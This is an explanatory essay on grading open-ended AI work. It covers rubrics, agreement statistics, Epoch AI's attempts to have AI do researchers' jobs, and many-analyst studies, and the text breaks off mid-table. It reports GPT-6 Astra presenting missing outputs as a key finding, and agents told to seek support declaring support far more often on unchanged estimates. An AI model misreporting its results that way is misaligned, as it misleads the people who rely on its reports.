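# Grading AI outputs that have no single right answer: expert review, rubrics and real-world task evaluation

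## Why some work has no answer key, and how graders are checked

Evaluating an AI system means giving it tasks and scoring what it produces. Some tasks can be scored without judgement. If the task is to add 4,812 and 977, a program compares the reply with 5,789, and anyone who repeats the check gets the same result. But if the task is to write a report on what changed in a year of hospital admissions data, two good analysts would write different reports, with different comparisons, charts and perhaps conclusions. Comparing one report with the other would not show whether either was any good.

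Much paid work is like the report, including legal memos, websites, changes to a large codebase, and interactive economic models. These are open-ended tasks, which many different pieces of work could satisfy, so no stored answer can settle whether a given one is good. An expert grader (a person with professional experience in the field) or another AI model usually judges the finished work, called the deliverable, and the judge needs checking too.

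Benchmarks, the standard task sets developers use to compare AI systems, mostly cover work that a program can check. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that real workplaces are messier: goals change partway through a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is any good. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, a guide for people who write command-line tasks for AI agents, tells them to reject any task with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". Bercovich also offers a rough test of a well-specified brief, which the report on hospital admissions would fail. Two experts each write a checking program from the brief, and any solution that passes one program should pass the other.

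### Why a program cannot settle the matter

The most common problem is that a task has many acceptable solutions. People who write checking programs usually have only their own solution in mind, so the programs reject other valid ones. Bercovich describes tests that check for Pandas, a Python library for handling tables, when the task didn't require it. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), a set of 60 software-engineering tasks, does not use hidden tests as the score because one test suite cannot fit all the valid solutions.

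Reducing the deliverable to a single number does not always make grading simple. *Grading the Grader* (2026) evaluates an AI data analyst on 153 questions whose stored answer is one number. The paper notes that small differences in method can give plausible but materially different results, more than one of which may be correct. Human experts who analyse the same dataset face the same problem. Finding the number in the system's output also took some work. The paper's grading method searches near set keywords and then uses a language model to allow for differences in format.

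Quality also has several dimensions, and improving one can worsen another. Each caveat makes a report more accurate but, past some point, harder to read. A program can count caveats and measure sentence length, but someone has to decide how much clarity a caveat is worth, and nothing in the report determines the answer. Simply counting features can give a near-perfect score to a badly flawed product. Heiner and colleagues give the example of a password manager that has every feature the client requested but displays the saved passwords in plain text. Evaluators cannot always rely on outcomes either. In *JudgmentBench*, a study of how lawyers grade AI-written legal work, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that a strong brief may lose because of bad facts or an unsympathetic judge, and a weaker one may win.

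Other faults stay hidden until someone opens the deliverable and uses it. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cookie-Bench*, describe a browser game in the style of Super Mario. A first inspection found all the mechanics in place and gave the game a high score, but a recording of an AI agent playing it showed that the character could not jump far enough to clear a gap. *WebRISE* (2026) describes a shopping cart that accepted a click to untick its only ticked item but then failed to update, whereas a working version set the total to zero and disabled the checkout. *VISTA* (2026) reports an audit of web applications from 12 AI systems, in which 90.1% of the scored deliverables had at least one control that did not respond. Software did the clicking in all these projects, so finding such faults is partly a matter of effort. But when the *WebRISE* researchers planted faults in working pages,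 their evaluator still missed some.

Experts also have standards they cannot fully list. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure the unlisted part. They collected 317 million real-world judgements of 2.8 million texts, including code changes that maintainers merged, papers that conferences accepted, stories that won prizes and jokes that readers voted up. They then trained models to predict those judgements from three kinds of input. One model used only what a program can measure, such as how many software tests went from failing to passing. Another also used scores on criteria that people can put into words, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. The last used the text itself. They estimated the unlisted part by how much the text improved predictions beyond the program measurements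 and written criteria.

Programs and written criteria together captured at least 85% of the preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but only 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. These figures deserve some caution because an algorithm searched for the criteria and could miss some. Spangher and colleagues estimated how much the missed criteria mattered, but they do not go so far as to call the remainder tacit knowledge. Many of the judgements are also upvotes and citation counts rather than expert verdicts. Written criteria accounted for more of the choice when experts or editors picked winners from a pool than when crowds voted, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants experts to write their standards down.

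The brief may also leave choices open. The requests in *sudo L7*, such as "Make this faster" or "Can we safely cache this?", are deliberately vague because real requests are. The engineer has to work out what matters, and sometimes the right deliverable is an explanation of why the obvious change would cause a larger problem. Bercovich distrusts this kind of vagueness, complaining in the guide that task authors often start with a brief that works and delete words until the AI fails, which makes the task tricky but not hard. I don't see these positions as flatly opposed, because whether the vagueness is a flaw depends on who could fill in the missing details.

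Working out what an unclear instruction means is part of the job if a competent engineer could do it by reading the code, but failure doesn't measure skill when only the author knows what the instruction meant.

### What a program can still check

A program can recompute the totals in a report, follow its links, count its pages and confirm that a spreadsheet opens. One task in *EvoClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, requires five Word documents and is graded by code alone. The checks include whether all five files exist, open and have the correct title as their top heading. For a security review of source code, a program confirms that each report lists at least three vulnerabilities, and an AI grader uses a list of criteria to grade the rest. This division is sensible because counting the vulnerabilities doesn't show whether they are real.

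*Exposía* (2026), which covers the grading of students' research proposals, sorts its criteria by the judgement they need. Formal criteria, such as page count or use of a template, can be checked without knowledge of the subject. Academic criteria, such as the quality of the language, need a careful reader, and expert criteria, such as the relevance of the theoretical framework, need someone from the field. The instructors also graded the feedback that students wrote on proposals, and the scheme has no formal criteria for that feedback.

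So the result of an automatic check works better as one piece of evidence than as the grade. Heiner and colleagues run automatic checks on 44 of their 60 tasks, mostly tests that came with the code. They pass the results to an AI grader and never count them as a score.

### Three ways of asking for a judgement

The simplest thing to ask of a grader is a holistic judgement, which is one overall verdict without separate marks for the parts. A mark out of 100 for an essay is holistic, and so is a client's decision to accept a website. *Cookie-Bench* uses holistic judgement for its AI grader, which gives a web page one score for how well it works and one for how it looks. *Cookie-Bench* argues that a checklist treats its items as equal and so doesn't show which failures are serious. However, an overall mark alone gives an outsider very little basis for challenging it.

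A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with points or weights, that is fixed before grading starts. The grader scores each criterion separately, so each mark has a recorded basis and different graders look at the same things. But the list only covers what its author thought of. Rubrics are also open to the halo effect, in which a grader's general impression of the work influences the marks for separate criteria. For example, a well-presented report can also get a generous mark for accuracy.

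In pairwise comparison, which educational researchers call comparative judgement, the grader sees two deliverables and says which is better. The method goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they put a number on one. Yang and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, add that comparison can pick up qualities such as persuasiveness that are hard to specify beforehand. However, it doesn't produce a list of reasons. *SoK* (2026), a review of grading for written legal answers, recommends rubrics as the default wherever someone may need to audit the grade, but acknowledges that pairwise comparison has been better at ranking legal answers.

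An AI model can take the grader's place in any of these, and is then called an automated grader or "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model). According to *SoK*, such a grader is usually treated as a predictor of the grade a human would give, and researchers validate it by its agreement with that grade. By this measure, it can do no better than match the human grade. Agreement on average can also hide errors on particular items. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score one-sentence interpretations of interviews with teachers. Its scores followed the broad trends in human ratings of the five models that wrote the sentences, but diverged from them on individual excerpts, particularly where the interpretation was not literal.

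### Reliability and validity

Grading is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, with the same grader or a different one. It is valid if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is reliable but not valid, because it gives the same reading whatever the temperature.

How closely human graders agree depends heavily on the task. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had three markers use reference answers to grade 1,151 answers to physics questions. All three gave the same mark on 76.7% of them. For short physics essays, five markers with experience of the course worked from general guidance. They all used the same narrow band of marks, so their marks differed by an average of only 6.84 points out of 100. But they ranked the essays in nearly unrelated orders,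 with an average correlation of 0.054 between two markers' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

A small average error can therefore mean very little. Yeadon and colleagues illustrate this with five essays whose reference marks are 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives the same five marks in reverse order gets the average and spread right but ranks the worst essay first. When the researchers showed their automated graders sample essays with marks attached, the graders' marks moved close to the human average, but their ranking of the essays still had almost no relation to the human ranking. However, the human markers were so inconsistent that there was hardly any ranking to match.

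Repeated grading improves reliability but may not improve validity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models score 2,377 student essays several times. Averaging a model's repeated scores made them stable but no more accurate, because the average kept the model's bias. The largest bias was in severity, a grader's general tendency to mark high or low. On a Portuguese-language exam with a 1,000-point scale, two models' scores could correlate equally well with the human marks and still differ by up to 219 points on the same essays. Correlation cannot detect this because a constant shift in scores does not affect it.

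Different graders can also agree with each other and all be wrong. They may share a preference for length or tidy formatting, or use a rubric that omits what matters. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this with seven AI graders that judged whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. The researchers made two kinds of small edit. Some changed only the wording, and the verdict stayed the same, as it should have, 94.5% of the time. Others changed the claim itself, for example from saying that a method may help in one river basin to saying that it helps in all of them. Human annotators had confirmed which way these edits moved the claim, so the verdict should have changed, but it did so only 31.9% of the time.

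Agreement with human labels is weaker evidence that an automated grader works than one would hope. Chen and colleagues also tried to predict the labels in five public collections, which researchers use to validate automated graders, from surface form alone. They predicted between 55% and 67% of the labels correctly. Each label was a choice between two answers, so guessing would get about half right. A grader could therefore score above chance on those collections without using the meaning of the text.

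With no answer key, researchers have to test the validity of grades indirectly. They can compare the grades with an outside fact, if a suitable one exists, or they can plant a difference in quality and see whether the graders notice, as with the edits to scientific claims. The second method only tests for the kinds of difference that someone thought to plant.

### Cohen's kappa: agreement beyond luck

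The plainest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of items on which two graders reach the same verdict. Its weakness is that two graders who never looked at the work would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the formula as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement one would expect if each grader handed out verdicts at random, at their own usual pass rate. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than luck, and a negative value is worse than luck.

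Take 100 deliverables that two graders each mark as pass or fail:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Grader A fails | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 40 + 30 = 70 deliverables, so raw agreement is 70%. Each grader passes 55% of the work. By chance alone, both would pass a deliverable 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of the time and both would fail it 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of the time, which makes chance agreement 50.5%. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39, which means their agreement is roughly two fifths of the way from chance to perfect.

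The same 70% agreement can mean much less. Suppose both graders pass 68 deliverables, both fail 2, and they split on the other 30 as before. Each now passes 83% of the work, chance agreement rises to about 72%, and kappa falls to about −0.06. Nearly all the agreement came from two lenient graders passing the same work. This matters whenever AI systems do very well or very badly on a set of tasks, because raw agreement will then look good almost regardless of how the graders behave.

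There is no agreed threshold for a good kappa. On a widely copied scale from 1977, 0.39 is "fair" and anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", but its makers had no evidence for the cut-offs. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest comparing how often graders disagreed with how often they would have disagreed by chance. In the worked example, the graders disagreed on 30 deliverables, about 61% of the 49.5 expected by chance. Kappa, like raw agreement, measures only reliability, so two graders who both pass every long report and fail every short one have a kappa of 1, whatever the reports' quality.

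### From comparisons to a scale

Pairwise comparisons produce a heap of wins and losses, and an evaluator usually wants a score for each deliverable or each AI system. The standard tool for the conversion is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each item a quality score and assumes that the gap between two scores fixes how often one item beats the other. If item i has score a and item j has score b, then

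P(i beats j) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of one half. With a = 1 and b = 0, the formula gives 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or 0.73, so i should win about 73 comparisons in every 100.

In practice, the evaluator starts with the win counts, and a computer searches for the scores that make those results most probable. With two items, the calculation is easy to do by hand. If i beats j in 75 of 100 comparisons, its odds of winning are 3 to 1, and the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. If j beats a third item, k, equally often, the gap between i and k is about 2.20, and the model predicts that i would beat k 90% of the time, even though nobody has compared them. This lets a leaderboard rank dozens of AI systems when most graders have seen only a few pairs.

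Elo ratings, which are used in chess, apply the same idea in different units. A gap of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and a gap of about 191 points to odds of 3 to 1.

The model assumes that a single score can represent quality, which is a strong assumption for work where improving one aspect can make another worse. Graders might prefer report A to B for its clarity, B to C for its depth and C to A for its accuracy, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle. The scores are also only relative, since adding 5 to all of them changes no prediction. The top-ranked item may therefore still be something no client would accept. One remedy is to include a human professional's version of the same work, called a reference deliverable, among the items that graders compare.

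## An Epoch AI researcher's own job: an interactive economic model and a data article

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, tried to get AI systems to do his job. He describes the attempt in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Ho picked three tasks that people at Epoch had done, mostly from his own work, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each with an AI system. He judged the results himself, passing only work he would use in practice, and none of them passed.

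This is holistic judgement at its simplest, with one verdict from the person who needs the work, no rubric and no second grader.

### Why Ho didn't use a benchmark

Ho thinks AI researchers have been "searching under the streetlight" by choosing clean, closed tasks because they want benchmarks that run automatically, quickly and often. The scores then carry over badly to messy work. His main example is GDPval, OpenAI's large set of realistic job tasks. The best models had matched human professionals on it by early 2026, yet AI's effect on the economy was still small. Ho would give up some rigour and convenience to test models on tasks that people really do.

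GDPval is an awkward example, because its main results come from experts who compare the AI's work with a professional's. Slow adoption could also explain a small economic effect, even if the benchmark measured the work perfectly. Neither objection applies to a narrower complaint from Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who reviewed benchmarks of economically valuable work a week after Ho's article. They expected progress on these benchmarks to correlate with usefulness, but found the tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation.

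Ho's own tasks also have this problem to some extent. He calls the first fairly well defined, and he supplied both the topic and the data for the second.

### Rebuilding the GATE page

GATE is Epoch's model of how AI automation might affect economic growth. It has more than forty parameters, and a computer solves it with a variant of gradient descent, which improves a trial solution in many small steps. Some optional parts make the simulation especially unstable. Epoch published a web page where visitors can set the parameters, view graphs of the results and read documentation.

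The task was to build a working copy as good as the published page. Ho used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gave it the paper, the original page, descriptions of the graphs and the range for each parameter. Only a handful of people outside Epoch had seen the code, so it was probably not in Claude's training data. Epoch's web developers had worked without a finished page to copy, but they could consult the economists who designed the model as they worked.

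Claude Code quickly produced a working site that looked good, but when Ho checked its predictions, many were far from the official ones. In one graph, annual growth in gross world product, the world's total output, started at 5–6%, fell to 3% as automation increased and rose back to 5–6% near full automation. The official simulation shows much higher growth. The copy also lacked the mode that lets visitors compare parameter settings.

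A program could have caught the wrong predictions, because the official simulation provides the correct answers for this part of the task. The evaluator would run the official simulation and the copy at the same settings and measure the gap between their curves. This requires access to the official model, and the evaluator must choose which settings to test and how large a gap to allow. Testing every combination of forty parameters is impractical, but testing the default settings and each parameter at both ends of its range would take only about eighty runs. The solver is sensitive, so two correct versions might differ slightly, and rerunning the official model from different starting points would show by how much.

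The program would probably do better than a reader here. Ho says most economists would find the copy's slow growth more plausible than the boom in the official version, though the dip in the middle should have puzzled them. A grader who only checked whether the graphs looked sensible might have passed the page.

A script can detect that the comparison mode is missing if the brief fixes the name of its button. Otherwise, a person or a browsing agent has to look for the feature, which could be anywhere on the page under any label. The feature also has to work, so a proper check would load two different settings and confirm that the page shows both sets of results.

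Ho expects later attempts to fail partly because of bugs that appear only when many people try different things on the site. Finding these bugs requires several people who didn't build the page, time for them to experiment, and a record of what they did. The same people could also report whether they understood the graphs, which can't be learned by comparing curves.

### Writing the article

For the second task, Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article he had already published, about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. He gave it the questions, outcomes and full results of a forecasting survey, with links to several recent Epoch articles as models of style. He also told it not to look at any other articles, so that it wouldn't find the published version, but this only works if Claude follows the instruction.

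The first draft had no graphs or source links, and it left out some of the survey questions. The prose was stiff, and the details of who had taken the survey came oddly late. Some explanations were unsupported. Forecasters had underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and Claude suggested that this was because cybersecurity tests get less public attention than coding or mathematics tests. Ho found no justification for this explanation.

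Ho's colleagues normally comment on his drafts, so he thought it unfair to stop there. He gave Claude two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments of a sentence or two each. Claude added graphs and links, but new problems appeared, such as text in the wrong part of a graph. The article was readable, but it still had so many small inaccuracies, stilted sentences and terms he found poorly explained that he preferred to rewrite it from scratch.

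A short script could have caught several of these faults:

- **Missing graphs and links.** The script counts the graphs and opens each link.
- **Missing survey questions.** It searches the draft for every question on the list. A draft may paraphrase a question, so a person or an AI model has to confirm the matches.
- **Wrong numbers.** Someone first has to connect each figure in the text to the survey data, and a program can then recompute it.
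- **Misplaced text in graphs.** If the evaluator has the code that drew the graph, a program can detect overlapping labels. It can't easily tell that a label sits beside the wrong line.

A person has to check the Cybench explanation by going through every claim about causes, looking for evidence in the data or the linked sources, and deciding whether it is enough. Using an automated grader for this would be risky, because the graders that Chen and colleagues tested seldom changed their verdict when an edit changed what a claim said. An editor who knows the newsletter can judge tone and structure, but an outsider is a better judge than Ho of which terms need explaining, because Ho already knows them.

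No single error made the article fail, so a rubric that scores faults one by one could miss why it failed. An evaluator could get closer to Ho's reason by comparing how long one editor takes to repair the draft with how long another takes to write the article from the same data. If the repair takes longer, the draft has saved no work.

The third task, which usually takes Ho about two hours, was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform. Claude's browser extension had trouble even copying the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, got the main text into Substack but made up the footnotes.

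### What one person's verdict can support

Ho is probably the best judge of whether he would use the work, since he is the user. His verdict is a weaker basis for conclusions about AI systems in general, or for comparison with a repeat of the test next year.

AI systems give different results from run to run, and Ho made only one or two attempts at each task. If a system succeeds on a share p of attempts, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a system can't do a task, because even one that succeeds 95% of the time fails on one attempt in twenty. Ten failures in a row would rule out, at the same 5% level, any success rate above about 26%. Ho's results are somewhat stronger evidence than a bare count of failures, because the deliverables missed by a wide margin. Repeating the article task ten times would also mean writing about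 four hundred comments. An evaluator could reuse one set of comments, but they wouldn't fit each new draft the way an editor's comments normally do.

Ho also knew that an AI had done the work, and he had written the published article himself. He was judging a possible replacement for himself in his own job, so he had a stake in the answer, though it isn't obvious which way that would push him. A blinded version would mix AI and human drafts based on the same data and give them to several editors, who would mark them separately before discussing them. The editors would need to be people who hadn't read the original, and someone else would have to pass on their feedback. This would show how much of the verdict was Ho's own taste, but it would be less like real work, where people usually know who wrote a draft and check it accordingly, and one person often decides whether to publish.

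Writing down the criteria before seeing a draft would also help. Ho could have listed what the article needed (every survey question covered, every number correct, evidence for each explanation). Other people could then apply the same standard to later models. However, Ho's actual reason, "I would rather start again", is hard to turn into a criterion.

Ho says he could have done much more to improve the results, but he wanted the test to reflect how he uses AI under his normal time constraints. He also acknowledges that some people get far more out of these systems than he does. His test is therefore a reasonable measure of what a busy researcher would have got in February 2026, but a poor measure of the best the models could do. Running each task twice, once with an hour of ordinary use and once with a specialist's set-up, would measure both separately, although the second run would be less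 like Ho's normal work.

The easiest improvement is to save the prompts, files, model versions, drafts and comments, which can be done without making the tasks less realistic. Ho names Claude Code as the tool for the GATE task but not the model it ran, so the test can't be repeated exactly. Publishing the records is less straightforward, because later models might train on them and then do well because they had already seen the material.

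### The forecasts, and the models of late 2026

Ho also forecast when an AI would succeed on its first try, by his own standard. For the article, a first try included the two rounds of comments. These are his estimates as of February 2026:

| Task | AI system tested | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE web page | Claude Code | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
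| Article from survey data | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copying an article to two sites | Claude's browser extension, ChatGPT Atlas | 10% | Mid-2028 |

For the GATE page, Ho started from time horizons. The evaluation group METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model can complete half the time. Ho expected time horizons to grow from about six hours to about a day by December. He guessed that the page would take a person several days, so the trend alone might suggest better odds than 10%. He lowered the odds because the economic simulation is fiddly and some bugs would be hard to find.

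He had no such trend for the article and calls that forecast "vibes-based". The case for fast progress was that AI writing had improved a lot, and he expected Claude's worst problems, which were with data analysis, graphs and missing context about his preferences, to improve too. One reason to expect slower progress was that AI companies earn more from coding. Ho counts about 1.7 million US software engineering jobs, with median pay of $133,000, against roughly 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Another was that good writing is hard to measure, which makes it hard to train for. He found the case for slower progress more convincing, even though he finds writing an article much easier than building the GATE page.

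Epoch has since run a larger version of the test, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's work, including interactive data tools and short research reports, which are similar to Ho's first two tasks. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get, which was more than in Ho's test. It had one attempt per task and no human help, so it got less feedback than in Ho's test. Epoch graded the work by hand against its own standards, according to Epoch AI's research overview, *AI adoption and use*.

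*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used a rubric, and the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Unlike Ho's pass-or-fail rule, a rubric can measure partial progress. But the models may have met the easier criteria, so 65% doesn't mean that they are two thirds of the way to doing the job. Epoch would have rejected all of the models' work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

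One of the failures shows why it still takes a reader to grade this kind of work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A program could have counted the missing answers, but to catch the error a grader had to ask why they were missing.

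Hong and colleagues also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable one on the first try most of the time. Epoch has partly automated that step. This step went wrong in Ho's article, so the change is progress, but if Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the average score could stay the same while AI takes over more of the work.

Hong (2026) describes a further round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which Epoch published in November. It covered six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This is consistent with Ho's low odds for the end of the year but is only a weak test of them, since someone who had put the chances at 30% would have expected the same result.

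### The same test in other jobs

Ho would like economists, lawyers, mathematicians and others whose work AI might affect to try the test on their own jobs. They would pick three tasks they do regularly, ideally ones that fill much of their time, and spend a while getting AI to attempt them. Then they would write down how far it got and what stopped it, and forecast when AI would overcome that obstacle. He warns against treating the latest forecast date as the end of the job. If AI learned to write good questions for Epoch's podcast, for example, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

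Some people are already doing something similar. Every (2026), a media company, is building a personal benchmark for each employee by turning the corrections people already give AI into checks for grading any model. Its head of evaluation ran his own benchmark and concluded that a smaller model could handle much of his daily work. Ho's forty comments would be good material for such a benchmark. At Platformer, a technology newsletter, a writer built an AI agent to imitate the columnist Casey Newton. With some help, it produced a column the writer thought "pretty good", whereas earlier agents had often sounded formulaic.

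The tasks, the amount of help, the judges and perhaps the models differed from Ho's, so these verdicts don't show a disagreement with Ho about how good AI is. To combine results from many professions, participants would have to use the same models and time limits and choose their tasks by a common rule. Otherwise, a lawyer who picks the hardest part of the job and one who picks the most tedious part could report opposite results for the same system.

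## Many analysts and two committees: how far human experts agree

Ho judged his three tasks alone, so his test can't show whether a colleague would have reached the same verdicts. Researchers have used two kinds of experiment to measure how often experts agree on work done by people. In a many-analyst study, separate teams analyse the same data to answer the same question, and the organisers compare the results. In the second kind, two committees judge the same papers independently.

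### Red cards and skin tone

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards, which send a player off, to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. Twenty-nine teams, with 61 analysts in total, received the same 146,028 records. Each record showed how many matches one player and one referee had shared and how many red cards the referee had given the player. Two raters who didn't know the research question had scored the players' skin tone from photographs.

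The study expresses the answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The median estimate was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams (69%) found a statistically significant positive effect, and the other nine found no significant effect in either direction.

The full range overstates the disagreement. The highest estimate was so imprecise that its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 78.66, and 15 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.21 and 1.39. But two teams with the same estimate, 1.28, reached different verdicts because only one had an interval narrow enough to exclude 1.

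The teams had made different choices, including 21 combinations of control variables. Some controlled for a player's club and league, which the data recorded at only one point in the player's career. The analysts argued about whether this was defensible, and the organisers asked the ten teams that had done it to rerun their models without those variables. Each team then decided which version to keep, so the spread in the final results already reflects feedback and debate.

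Silberzahn and colleagues found little evidence that the good analysts agreed and the weak ones produced the spread. Before anyone saw the results, the analysts rated how suitable each other's methods were. The better-rated analyses had a median estimate of 1.31 and the others 1.28, with a similar spread in both groups. Later, two or three specialists in each technique checked the final analyses for seven possible statistical problems. Their confidence in an analysis had almost no correlation with its estimate (−0.03). Teams with more statistical expertise also varied about as much as the rest. With only 29 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect of quality, and the ratings may have been unreliable.

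Many readers treated the study as a verdict on social science as a whole, which prompted Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) to reanalyse the data in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*. A single question about football is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. In a much broader test, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts retest it on the original data. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect, and 57% came within 0.20. The reanalyses matched the original conclusion more often, with 74% supporting it, nearly a quarter inconclusive and 2% finding the opposite, according to *Same Data, Divergent Results*, a summary by the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break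 (2026).

In brain imaging, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues had 70 teams test nine hypotheses on the same set of scans, and the teams' results also varied, as *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* describes.

### Marking an analysis by its distance from a reference

If an evaluator passed only estimates within 10% of the median, 1.31, ten of the 29 teams that analyzed the red-card data would fail. With a tolerance of 5%, 21 would fail. In practice the evaluator wouldn't know the median and would probably use one expert's answer as the reference. If that expert came from the team that got 1.03, 24 of the other 28 teams would fail at the 10% tolerance.

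Some of those analyses may deserve to fail, but the quality ratings give no reason to think the failing ones were generally worse than the passing ones. The evaluator would mostly measure how closely an analyst's choices resembled the reference analyst's. A wider tolerance would fail fewer competent analysts but also pass more analyses that came close to the reference result by mistake. A stored result works for the GATE page because the official simulation determines the correct curves. For an open question, the grader has to check whether the method suits the question, whether the code does what the report claims, and whether the conclusion follows from the estimates.

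In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Pörtner reports that 146 teams estimated the same causal effect under different constraints. Giving them a shared research design reduced agreement, partly because teams made mistakes in following it. Agreement improved when the organisers also restricted how the teams cleaned and prepared the data. An evaluator who wants comparable answers should therefore probably start by supplying clean data.

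### AI analysts disagree too

Human many-analyst studies take years of work, but AI agents can repeat them in hours, and several groups tried this in 2026. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that even a single model with the same prompt and settings can give different results from one run to the next.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a US stock-market fund and six questions modelled on a study of 164 human teams. When asked how trading volume had changed, agents that measured it in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both measures are defensible. But the agents tried a narrower range of methods than the human teams had. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of the human teams had chosen, although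 the wording of the instructions may have steered the agents away from it. The agents' choices also differed by AI model. For market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet chose one kind of measure, while every agent running Claude Opus chose another.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found more variety. They repeated a study in which 73 human teams had tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Over 20 runs, OpenAI's Codex used about as wide a range of methods as 20 of the human teams. Claude Code tried about 53 statistical specifications per run, compared with 16 for a human team. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. This study and the previous one used different questions, models and measures of variety, so they don't settle whether AI analysts vary more or less than people. On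 the red-card data, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, found that Codex consistently leaned towards yes over 100 runs, despite changes to the input that shouldn't matter, such as added irrelevant columns. Its answers changed clearly when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real pattern.

The red-card teams may have disagreed partly because they were estimating slightly different things. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, removed this source of variation by telling AI analysts exactly which quantity to estimate. They ran about 5,000 analyses on three datasets, including the red-card data, and an AI auditor rejected a third of the runs as invalid. Results still varied widely across the remaining runs. The prompt also had a large effect. Analysts told to hunt for supporting results backed the hypothesis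 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than analysts told it was implausible.

A grader who looks only at the estimates can miss this kind of influence. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its reports declaring support rose from 10% to 90%, but the estimates barely changed. The agent had left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. A grader would need to see that rule, preferably written before the analysis began.

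How good an AI analyst looks also depends on whether its results are compared with published results or with those of human reanalysts. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), effect sizes from AI reanalyses had a correlation of 0.46 with the published results but only 0.11 with the human reanalysts' results.

Gao and Xiao tried two ways of getting the agents to agree. Written reviews from other AI agents left the spread almost unchanged. They then showed every agent the five top-rated reports. Among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80–99%, but largely because they copied those reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement reached by copying is not evidence that the answer is right, which is a good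 reason to collect graders' verdicts before they see anyone else's.

### The same papers before two committees

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested how consistent its reviewing is. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 as programme chairs and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 repeat in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Each time, the organisers randomly chose about a tenth of the submissions and sent each one to two separate committees. A committee normally had at least three reviewers and an area chair, who led the discussion and recommended a decision. In 2021 the committees didn't know that another committee had the same papers.

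| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
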